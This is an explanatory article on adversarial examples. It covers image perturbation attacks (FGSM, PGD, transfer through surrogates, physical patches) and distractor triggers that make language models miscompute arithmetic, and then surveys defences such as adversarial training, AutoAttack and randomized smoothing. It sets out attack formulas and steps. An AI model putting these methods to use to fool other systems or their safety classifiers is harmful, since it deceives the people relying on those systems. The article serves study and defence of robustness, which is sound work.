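# Adversarial inputs that make AI models misread images and get arithmetic wrong

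## What an adversarial input is and how a model comes to misread it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that an AI model gets it wrong, although a person would still get it right. The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which changed the pixels of a panda photograph by amounts too small to notice. An image classifier that had labelled the photograph "panda" then labelled it "gibbon". Changes to text can also cause errors. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) gave language models a school problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and added that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, subtracted the five small kiwis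 and answered 185.

### From pixels to a confidence percentage

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is usually three whole numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue. A picture 384 pixels on a side is a list of 384 × 384 × 3 = 442,368 numbers, and that list is all the model receives. A classifier multiplies the numbers by weights (values set during training), combines the results through many layers, and outputs one score for each possible label.

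A formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages. It raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

confidence in label k = exp(score of k) / sum of exp(score) over all labels

Suppose a toy classifier has two labels, "panda" and "gibbon". If panda scores 5 and gibbon scores 3, the percentages are 88 and 12. If the gibbon score rises to 8 and the panda score stays at 5, they become 5 and 95. Because the percentages always add up to 100, this classifier would also label a teapot as a panda or a gibbon, quite possibly with high confidence.

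Such a percentage is the chance that the answer is right only if the model is calibrated, meaning that 80 of every 100 answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a small five-layer network of a 1990s design with a 110-layer one. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The researchers suggest, without claiming to have proved the cause, that a large network soon classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly and can then still lower its training error (the "loss") by raising its confidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that calibration got worse in every model tested when the test pictures differed from the training data.

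Calibration is an average over pictures that nobody chose to fool the model, so even a perfectly calibrated model could be confidently wrong on the few that an attacker picks. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, a network misread 89.4% of the adversarial examples, at an average confidence of 97.6%. For the panda image, course slides from the University of Toronto give the model's confidence as 58% in "panda" before the change and 99% in "gibbon" after it.

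To find such a picture, the attacker uses the gradient, a list of numbers that measure how the model's error changes when each input value changes slightly. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the model's weights, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels instead. For example, the attacker slightly raises or lowers a pixel's red value, depending on which increases the error.

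Each nudge barely changes the score, but together they can change it a lot because there are so many of them and they all push it the same way. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 442,368 pixel values, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the average weight has a size of 0.001. Moving every value by one step out of 255 in whichever direction helps the attack then shifts the score by about 1.7. Moving every value by eight steps shifts it by almost 14, compared with the panda's lead of 2 in the toy example. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, and researchers still disagree about how much of the failure this arithmetic explains.

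### How a chat model takes in a picture

A chat model represents images and text internally as embeddings, which are lists of numbers, instead of scoring a fixed list of labels. Its vision encoder turns an image into embeddings. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a family of public encoders from OpenAI that many researchers use. Its developers trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts, so that a picture's embedding is similar to that of its own caption but not to those of other pictures' captions.

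A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. It joins such an encoder to a language model through a small network called the projector. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper behind the open model LLaVA, used a CLIP encoder and a projector made of a single matrix of trainable numbers. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) still uses this design, and trains only the projector while leaving the encoder and a text-only language model unchanged.

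The sizes in one small open model, which *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) documents, make the path concrete:

1. The encoder divides a 384 × 384 picture into a grid of 27 × 27 patches, 729 in all, and produces 1,152 numbers for each.
2. The projector converts each of these lists into one of 2,048 numbers, the length that this language model uses for a token (a word or piece of a word).
3. The 729 converted lists take their places in the sequence, among the tokens of the user's question.
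4. The language model processes the whole sequence as if all of it were text.

Larger pictures need more tokens. The models in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) split a picture into up to 12 tiles plus a thumbnail, and compress each tile from 729 tokens to 243. Some designs connect the vision encoder and the language model with something more elaborate than a projector.

In the projector design, the language model receives the image's embeddings but not its pixels. If the embeddings of an altered panda photograph resemble those of a gibbon, the language model may write a fluent, detailed description of a gibbon. It can still detect a clash with the user's question or the rest of the scene, but it can't check the photograph itself. A weakness of 2014 classifiers can therefore carry over to a chat model. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026)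 points out that encoders can inherit the flaws of the image models they come from, so pictures made to fool an ordinary classifier can also fool the encoder of a much larger system.

### The attack as a search problem

Write x for the list of pixel values, f(x) for the model's answer and y for the correct answer. The attacker adds a second list d, the perturbation, which holds one change for each value in x. The attack also has a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon): the most that any pixel value may change. The task is to find a d such that

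|dᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, and

- f(x + d) ≠ y, in an untargeted attack, where any wrong answer will do; or
- f(x + d) = t, in a targeted attack, where t is one wrong answer chosen beforehand.

Attackers usually search for adversarial inputs using the model's loss, because it changes smoothly while the answer changes abruptly. In Jain and colleagues' formulation, an untargeted attacker makes the loss for the correct answer as large as the perturbation budget allows, and a targeted attacker makes the loss for the target answer t as small as possible. Targeted attacks are harder because only one answer counts as success.

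Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" and gave the first formal statement of the problem in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest perturbation that produced it, measuring its total size across the image. A fixed limit ε on the change to each pixel value has the advantage that two studies can report results at the same ε.

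The table shows what a budget allows for one pixel, using two possible red values, a middling 120 and a bright 250.

| Budget | A red value of 120 may become | A red value of 250 may become | Largest change, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 119 to 121 | 249 to 251 | 0.4% |
| 8/255 | 112 to 128 | 242 to 255 | 3.1% |
| 16/255 | 104 to 136 | 234 to 255 | 6.3% |

The bright value stops at 255 because no pixel can go higher. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how attack programs clip any value that would fall outside the scale.

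The panda attack changed each value by at most about one step. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the researchers altered the fractional numbers that go into the network by so little that the picture's ordinary 8-bit version did not change. Saving the altered panda as a normal image file would therefore have erased the attack. Someone who uploads such a file to a chat model has to change values in whole steps. Even with a limit of one step, each of 442,368 values can go down, stay the same or go up, so the number of permitted pictures has more than 200,000 digits.

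The budget is a rough substitute for a human judgement that the picture still shows the same thing. A change of 16 steps can be visible as grain in a clear sky. Rotating a photograph by two degrees can exceed any of these budgets at thousands of pixels, but nobody would misread the result.

A chat model's output f(x + d) is a sentence, so researchers must decide what counts as a wrong one. One study may count any description that leaves out the picture's true subject, while another may count only descriptions that name the subject the attacker chose. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, depends on that choice, so rates from different studies are often not comparable. An attacker can also target the encoder without using the output sentence, by choosing d so that the embedding of the altered picture moves close to that of another picture.

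### What the attacker has access to

All of this assumes that the attacker can compute a gradient, which requires the model's internal parameters. An attack with that access is called a white-box attack, and one without it is called a black-box attack. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also recognises gray-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights. White-box access is a strong assumption for a commercial product, but researchers study it because it is the worst case. A defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge should survive a less informed one.

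A black-box attacker has two main methods. The first is to send the model many slightly different inputs and infer from the replies which changes help. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier, and some need only its final labels, not its scores. The second is to compute the adversarial example on a surrogate, a public model the attacker has full access to, and then test whether it transfers, meaning that it also works on the closed model.

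One surprising early finding was that adversarial examples transfer between models, though at widely varying rates. Szegedy and colleagues trained six small digit-reading models, computed adversarial examples on each, and fed them to the other five. The second model misread between 2% and 87% of them, depending on the pair. The choice of surrogate therefore matters a lot in attacks on closed chat models, and public encoders such as CLIP are natural candidates.

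### Why text needs a different rule

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. No viewer would notice a pixel's red value change from 120 to 121, but changing "double" to "triple" in an arithmetic problem, or 44 kiwis to 45, makes it a different problem. Gradients are also less useful for text, because they may point to an embedding that lies between words and matches none of them. In Communications of the ACM's *When Images Fool AI Models*, the researcher Ashwinee Panda says that working out which words to feed a model is harder than changing a few pixels. Researchers with access to a model's internals can adjust the embeddings directly, as Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did with OpenAI's reasoning models in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, but no user could type the result.

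Text attacks therefore replace the budget with a condition on meaning. A reader can see the added text, but it must not change the correct answer. If q is the question, y its correct answer and s the added text, the attacker wants f(q + s) ≠ y while y remains the correct answer to q + s.

The kiwi clause meets this condition, since a small kiwi still counts as one kiwi. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote such clauses to test reasoning in general and did not search for wordings that would make a particular model fail. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) searched for triggers, short irrelevant texts that cause errors when added to many different maths problems. They used a cheaper model as the surrogate before moving to stronger ones. Attacks on arithmetic can also be targeted. Zaremba and colleagues tried to make models answer 42 whatever the question, or give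 either the correct answer plus one or seven times the correct answer.

The requirement that a changed problem keep its original meaning is less precise than a limit on pixel changes, and someone has to check each case. If an added sentence makes a problem ambiguous, an answer marked wrong may come from a reasonable reading of it.

### Neighbouring problems

Models often make mistakes on blurred photographs and hard sums without anyone intending it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed in a way chosen to cause an error. Szegedy and colleagues showed how much this choice matters by testing a classifier on handwritten digits. It still got 51% right when random noise made the digits hardly readable. Changes roughly a sixteenth as strong as the noise, but computed to make the classifier fail, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

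In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data and the model learns the fault. An adversarial example changes only the input to a model that is already trained, which is why NIST classifies these attacks as "evasion". Backdoor attacks combine the two. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later includes the same pattern in an input to the trained model to cause the error. The triggers in maths problems work without any tampering with the training data.

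Prompt injection is content in the input data that the model follows as an instruction, such as a command on a web page to forward the user's email. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model break its safety rules.

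## 2013 to 2017: the panda labelled a gibbon and the first attack methods

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to see could make an accurate image-recognition network give the wrong label. Researchers in the field had mostly assumed that a network with high accuracy on new photographs would also be stable under such changes, since they can't turn a dog into another animal. Szegedy and colleagues noted that the usual arguments for deep networks implicitly relied on this assumption, expecting a network to still give the correct label a high probability when an image was close enough to a training picture. Researchers in computer security had less reason to be surprised, because they had already spent about nine years fooling classifiers on purpose.

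### Spam filters and malware detectors

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed how to get spam past a filter by changing a few words. The filters they studied were linear, meaning they gave each word a weight and added up the weights. A spammer could misspell the words most strongly weighted towards spam, or add words typical of legitimate email, and still keep the message readable.

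Many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool than linear ones. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov seemed to confirm this when their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. Biggio and Roli object that this attack suited linear classifiers, so its failure was little evidence of how the detector would do against a better attack.

A better method soon followed in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared at a conference in 2013. The method used the gradient of the classifier's score to change a file a little at a time, always in the direction that made it look more legitimate. Whenever the total change exceeded a set limit, the method moved the file back to that limit. The paper tested this on detectors that counted keywords in PDF files, which an attacker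 can easily add but can't easily remove without corrupting the file. An attacker with full knowledge of a linear detector could almost always get a malicious file through by adding 5 to 10 keywords.

The neural networks in the same experiments at first looked much more robust, because their scores were nearly flat over large regions. The gradient there was close to zero, so the search stopped almost at once. The team then added a second term to the objective that pulled each file towards known legitimate files, and the attack worked much better.

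Biggio and colleagues also argued that an attacker should limit how much the input changes, then make the classifier as confidently wrong as possible within that limit. If the attacker instead makes the smallest change that works, the file only just crosses the boundary, and a defender can catch it by shifting the threshold slightly. Most later attacks on images also maximize the classifier's error within a fixed limit.

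### Ostriches

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's team wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change its label. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

Their main photographic test used AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time. They altered randomly chosen photographs, and AlexNet then labelled them all "ostrich". Across 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. They report succeeding with every picture they tried, on every network they studied.

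The discovery that adversarial examples transfer between networks was harder to explain. The team's six digit-reading models shared many mistakes, which would not be expected if each network had its own random flaws. To test whether shared training data was responsible, the team split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Adversarial examples computed for a network trained on the first half caused an error rate of 5.9% in a network of the same design trained on the second half, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar strength. This effect was small, but when the team strengthened the same changes by roughly 60%, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for equally strong noise. At least part of the vulnerability must therefore come from something the two networks shared besides their training pictures.

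Szegedy and colleagues suggested, as a tentative explanation, that adversarial examples might be extremely rare and yet lie close to every picture. Rational numbers are similar: there is one close to every real number, but a randomly chosen real number is almost never rational. They said they did not have a deep understanding of how often adversarial examples occur.

### One step along the gradient

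The 2013 method needed a long optimisation for every picture. In December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with one formula, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

As before, x is the original picture and y its correct label. θ stands for the model's weights, J for the loss and ∇ₓJ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The sign function keeps only whether each entry in the gradient is positive or negative. For example, if the entries for three pixel values are 0.3, −0.002 and 0.05, the attack adds ε to the first value, subtracts ε from the second and adds ε to the third. The second value barely affects the loss, but the attack changes it as much as the others because the budget limits each value separately, so the attacker would gain nothing by changing it less. The calculation takes one pass of backpropagation, the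 standard procedure for computing gradients.

The paper illustrated this method with a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a Google classifier, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. With ε = .007, it labelled the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The paper also shows the perturbation alone, which looks like coloured static and which GoogLeNet labelled "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. The gibbon label therefore came from combining the perturbation with the panda, not from a faint picture of a gibbon in the static. An ε of .007 corresponds to about one step in the pixel values of an ordinary 8-bit image, because GoogLeNet converts pixels to a scale wider than 0 to 1.

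Retellings often misdate the figure to 2013, the year of Szegedy and colleagues' paper, which had ostriches but no panda. They also often call the gibbon a monkey, although gibbons are apes.

Error rates matter more than a single picture because they show how often the method works. On handwritten digits with ε = .25, a simple softmax classifier misread 99.9% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 79.3%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, a more complex network misread 87.15% at ε = .1, with 96.6% confidence. At ε = .25, a pixel can change by a quarter of the whole scale, which is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because a pixel in these digits means little more than "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the altered digits easily.

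The FGSM formula is exact for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through a squashing function, so no other change within the same size limit could do more damage to such a model. One logistic regression model told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which FGSM raised to 99%.

### Why random noise does so little

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many small changes to an input add up. If the weights in a weighted sum of n inputs have average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the most damaging direction changes the sum by ε × m × n. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs even though ε stays the same.

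Take a colour picture 224 pixels on a side, which has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.007. Each input then moves the score by 0.00007, and if the attacker chooses every sign, the total is

150,528 × 0.00007 ≈ 10.5

If the signs are random instead, about half of the changes push the score up and the other half push it down, so they nearly cancel. The typical size of what remains grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

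√150,528 × 0.00007 ≈ 388 × 0.00007 ≈ 0.03

The chosen signs are therefore 388 times as effective as random signs, even though no pixel value moves any further. Shifting the score by 10.5 with random signs would typically require moving every value by about 2.7, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1.

A model's accuracy on noisy pictures is thus a very poor measure of how well it resists an attacker. Almost all of the enormous number of possible perturbations act like random noise, so random testing will practically never find a damaging one. This fits the contrast Szegedy and colleagues saw between heavy noise and much weaker computed changes.

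Adding random noise to training images gives little protection against adversarial inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another with random changes of any size up to ε. FGSM still produced error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

The team argued that deep networks, though not weighted sums, behave much like them because designers choose nearly linear components, which make networks easier to train. This is one theory among several, but the arithmetic about chosen and random signs holds for any model whose score is roughly linear over the small distance the budget allows.

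### Many small steps

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original picture, and relies on it for the whole distance. In a deep network the gradient can change along the way, so the direction that was best at the start may not be best halfway. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, combined such steps with random starting points. Their method is projected gradient descent (PGD), and its update rule is

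xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where xᵗ is the picture after t steps, α is the size of one step and Π is the projection. It works as follows:

1. Start from a random picture within the budget around the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value has moved further than ε from the original, put it back at the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
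5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, chosen in advance.
6. If time allows, start again from another random picture and keep the most damaging result.

Suppose a red value is 120 in the original and the budget is 8, so the value must stay between 112 and 128. Each step is 2, and the random start puts the value at 125. The first step raises it to 127. The second would raise it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128. By then thousands of other values have changed too, and the new gradient may point towards a lower red value. If it does, the third step lowers the value to 126. FGSM, with the same first gradient, would have moved the value straight to 128 and left it there.

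The name "descent" can be confusing because an untargeted attack increases the loss. The method does this by descending on the loss with its sign reversed. Kurakin and colleagues also ran a targeted version, aimed at the label the classifier rated least likely. ImageNet, the photograph collection they used, has so many labels that an untargeted attack may only swap one breed of sled dog for another. Aiming for the least likely label produces bigger mistakes, such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane.

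The extra steps make the attack much more effective. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked ResNet-50, a public classifier, with a budget of 16/255. One step fooled it 49.2% of the time, and ten steps 99.6%. More steps also lowered the accuracy of a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples to make it more robust, so testing it only with FGSM would have overestimated its robustness. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, it classified 87.3% of ordinary pictures correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20.

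Running an attack of this kind cannot prove that it has found the worst picture within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several pictures and found that the final losses were all close together. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but accepted that isolated worse cases might exist. Biggio and Roli point out that projected-gradient attacks were not new, and the 2013 attack on PDF detectors did have a projection step. But PGD is the version that lasted, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack.

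### Attacking a model through a surrogate

FGSM and PGD need the model's gradient, which the owner of a commercial system keeps private. An attacker without the gradient can compute the attack on a surrogate model and transfer it to the target. Biggio and colleagues had already tried this in 2013. They collected 100 PDF files, recorded how the target detector labelled them and trained a surrogate on those labels. Attacks computed on the surrogate succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with full knowledge of the target.

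In 2016 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published two papers that developed this into a practical black-box attack. As Biggio and Roli describe it, the attacker sends chosen inputs to the target and uses its outputs to improve the surrogate. The method also defeated defensive distillation, which made the protected model's gradients hard to use but did not remove the weakness. An attacker could still work out how to change an input by using a surrogate with a smoother score.

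Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested that this works because models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change to the input that causes an error in one is likely to cause an error in another. If so, the models should tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers computed adversarial examples on a deep network and gave them to a simple softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, their labels matched 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which behaves much less like a weighted sum, the figure was 54.3%. The researchers concluded that near-linear behaviour explains a significant part of why adversarial examples transfer between models, but not all of it.

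A perturbation computed on one surrogate may still exploit quirks that the target does not share. Liu and colleagues, also in 2016, attacked an ensemble of surrogates instead. With k surrogates, one simple form of the idea is to find a single perturbation d within the budget that makes

J₁(x + d, y) + J₂(x + d, y) + … + Jₖ(x + d, y)

as large as possible. A change that fools only one model adds to one term of the sum, while a change that fools them all adds to every term. The search therefore favours weaknesses that the surrogates have in common, and an unseen model may well have them too. Biggio and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2013, when they proposed averaging the output of several surrogates to get a better estimate of the target.

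Taking more steps doesn't necessarily make adversarial examples better at fooling other models. In Wang and colleagues' tests, examples computed on ResNet-50 in one step fooled VGG-16, an older classifier, 54.6% of the time. Examples computed in ten steps almost always fooled ResNet-50 itself but fooled VGG-16 only 36.5% of the time, probably because repeated steps fit the perturbation too closely to ResNet-50. Adding momentum, which carries over part of the direction from earlier steps, raised the rate on VGG-16 to 57.9%.

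### Printed photographs, road signs, a turtle and a toaster

All of these attacks fed a digital file directly to the model. A camera adds blur, noise and changes in lighting and angle, and it was unclear whether a computed perturbation would still work after these changes. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and gave the cropped pictures to Inception v3, the classifier they had used to compute the attack. They worked in normal indoor light and pointed the phone roughly straight at the page. The table shows how many pictures the classifier still labelled correctly at a budget of 16/255.

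| Attack | Altered picture as a digital file | Altered picture, printed and photographed | Original picture, printed and photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Repeated steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

Each row comes from about 100 randomly chosen pictures, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. The crude one-step attack was just as effective after printing and photographing, while the repeated-step attack, which was nearly perfect on digital files, lost most of its effect. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps produce subtler perturbations, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. They did not adapt their attacks to the camera, so a more specialised attack could do at least this well. They also showed some of the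 prints to a phone app that used a different model, and it mislabelled them too. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* cautions that nobody had tested such prints at more extreme angles and distances.

Later attacks were designed to work through a camera. Sharif and colleagues (2016) attacked face recognition with patterns printed on glasses frames, where they could change the colours as much as they liked. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that another team's stickers on stop signs often fooled road-sign classifiers in drive-by tests, in which the distance and angle to the camera varied. These tests weaken other researchers' earlier argument that such attacks were no concern for self-driving cars because the view from a moving car keeps changing. They don't settle the matter, since that argument was about object detection, where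 the system must also find the sign in the scene.

A change of angle could defeat the earlier attacks. Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine* describes an altered picture of a cat that a classifier labelled "guacamole" when upright and "cat" when turned sideways. LabSix, a group of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later made a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle.

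In December 2017 researchers at Google, among them Tom Brown, described an attack that didn't try to hide the change. When they placed a small, brightly coloured patch near a banana, a classifier labelled the scene "toaster". They optimised the patch over many different simulated scenes so that it would work in different lighting and orientations. The attacker does not need to know what else will be in the picture, which makes the patch more practical than a perturbation computed for one photograph. It is a less clear case of misperception, though, because the patch itself looks like a psychedelic toaster. The classifier was partly right about what was in front of the camera, and its mistake was to give the patch more weight than the banana.

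## 2015 to 2026: attempts to make image models robust

Adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks against itself, has held up better than any other defence. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in the panda paper, using one-step FGSM examples. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, extended it to ImageNet and found that it protected models against one-step attacks. Some of their models did better on adversarial examples than on ordinary pictures. The attack used the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation revealed the label, and the models had learned to exploit that. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large one-step perturbations had no robustness to PGD.

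### Training on the worst case

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as two nested problems:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over |dᵢ| ≤ ε of J(θ, x + d, y) ]

The inner problem is the untargeted attack that PGD carries out. The outer problem is the trainer's: find weights θ for which even the worst loss within the budget is small. If training brought the worst loss close to zero for a picture, no perturbation within the budget could change the network's answer on it. In practice, the training works like this:

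1. Take a batch of training pictures and run a few steps of PGD on each, against the network as it now stands.
2. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the correct labels.
3. Move on to the next batch and attack again, since the old perturbations no longer fit the new weights.

Step 2 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions when the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for a neural network, but the loss on altered pictures fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

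Their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and did better against attacks transferred from other networks. Its accuracy was 86.0%, almost as high as without any attack, when PGD ran on a normally trained copy, and 64.2% when PGD ran on another adversarially trained copy.

PGD training is slow because each PGD step needs its own pass of backpropagation. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) estimates that it takes as long as ordinary training multiplied by the number of steps. That project ran parallel workers on 53 machines to bring PGD training to ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) cite a range of 3 to 30 times the computation of ordinary training.

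The network also has to be larger, because a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary than an ordinary one. The boundary has to separate the training pictures and also stay clear of a small box around each one. Some small networks that learned well from ordinary pictures gave every picture the same label when Mądry and colleagues trained them against PGD.

Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered pictures, which affects every user even when nobody attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The robust models' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. The gap was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures like CIFAR-10 but with 100 labels, or 14.0 points when counting only exact matches of design.

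Finally, the protection is fitted to the limit on the size of changes used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit-reading network with a limit of ε = 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply soon after attacks exceeded it. Robustness to small changes in every pixel also carries over only partly to attacks whose size is measured in other ways.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Researchers proposed many defences that needed less computation, and most of them failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them, like defensive distillation, only made the gradient useless to an attacker. The team broke six of these completely and one partly.

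One defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually doesn't change the string, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Combined with adversarial training, the defence appeared to keep 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the model's answer, but a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, lower than with adversarial training alone.

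Another defence resized and padded each picture at random, so that an attacker could not know what the classifier would receive. Its designers had said that attacking all the random choices at once was "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over a sample of the choices, which reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 32.8% to 0%. They could not improve on the attacks that Mądry and colleagues had already reported against their own defence, adversarial training.

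The original results contained warning signs. A white-box attack should never do worse than a black-box one, but examples transferred from another model had cut the thermometer defence's accuracy to 67%, while its designers' white-box attack had left it at 80%. It is also suspicious if a single-step attack works better than one with many steps, or if an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.

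Athalye and colleagues concluded that every new defence needs to be tested with an adaptive attack. Such an attack is designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works, and is limited only by the stated budget. One successful attack refutes a defence, while any number of failed attacks may only mean that nobody has tried the right one.

### Standard tests

Adaptive attacks take skill, and inventors often test their own defences. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) noted that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. They built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, the third is another white-box attack, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs.

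One of the PGD versions fixes a weakness in the usual loss. Take the toy classifier that scores panda at 5 and gibbon at 3, and multiply both scores by 100. The answers stay the same, but the confidence in "panda" is now so close to 100% that a computer rounds it to exactly 100%. The gradient of the usual loss is then zero and PGD stops, although the classifier is no more robust than before. Croce and Hein replaced the loss with a ratio:

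−(score of the correct label − highest score of a wrong label) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the top and bottom alike, so the ratio doesn't change. (It needs at least three labels.)

AutoAttack was tested on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10 points lower. AutoAttack was presented as a minimum test for new defences, since a fixed set of attacks can't cover every design. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that grew out of this work, ranks models by AutoAttack, with adaptive attacks as a complement. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

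### Randomized smoothing and its certificate

These tests can show only that particular attacks failed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) offered a proof of robustness instead. Its method makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original picture only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the vote can change only by a limited amount.

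Suppose that the noise has standard deviation σ, that the winning label gets at least a share p of the votes, and that every other label gets at most 1 − p. The answer then cannot change for any perturbation whose total size is less than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Total size here means the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, R is about 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

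| Certified radius | Correct and certified, ImageNet | Correct on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The certificate holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, which AutoAttack can't offer, but only if the total change stays within a small radius. In a picture 224 pixels on a side, a radius of 0.5 lets an attacker who changes every value equally change each one by only about a third of a step. Changing every value by four steps gives a total change of about 6. The certificate doesn't cover a rotated picture or a bright sticker if the total change exceeds the radius. It guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so the answer may still be wrong. Because a computer can only sample the noisy copies, the guarantee holds with high probability.

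### The record on robust accuracy

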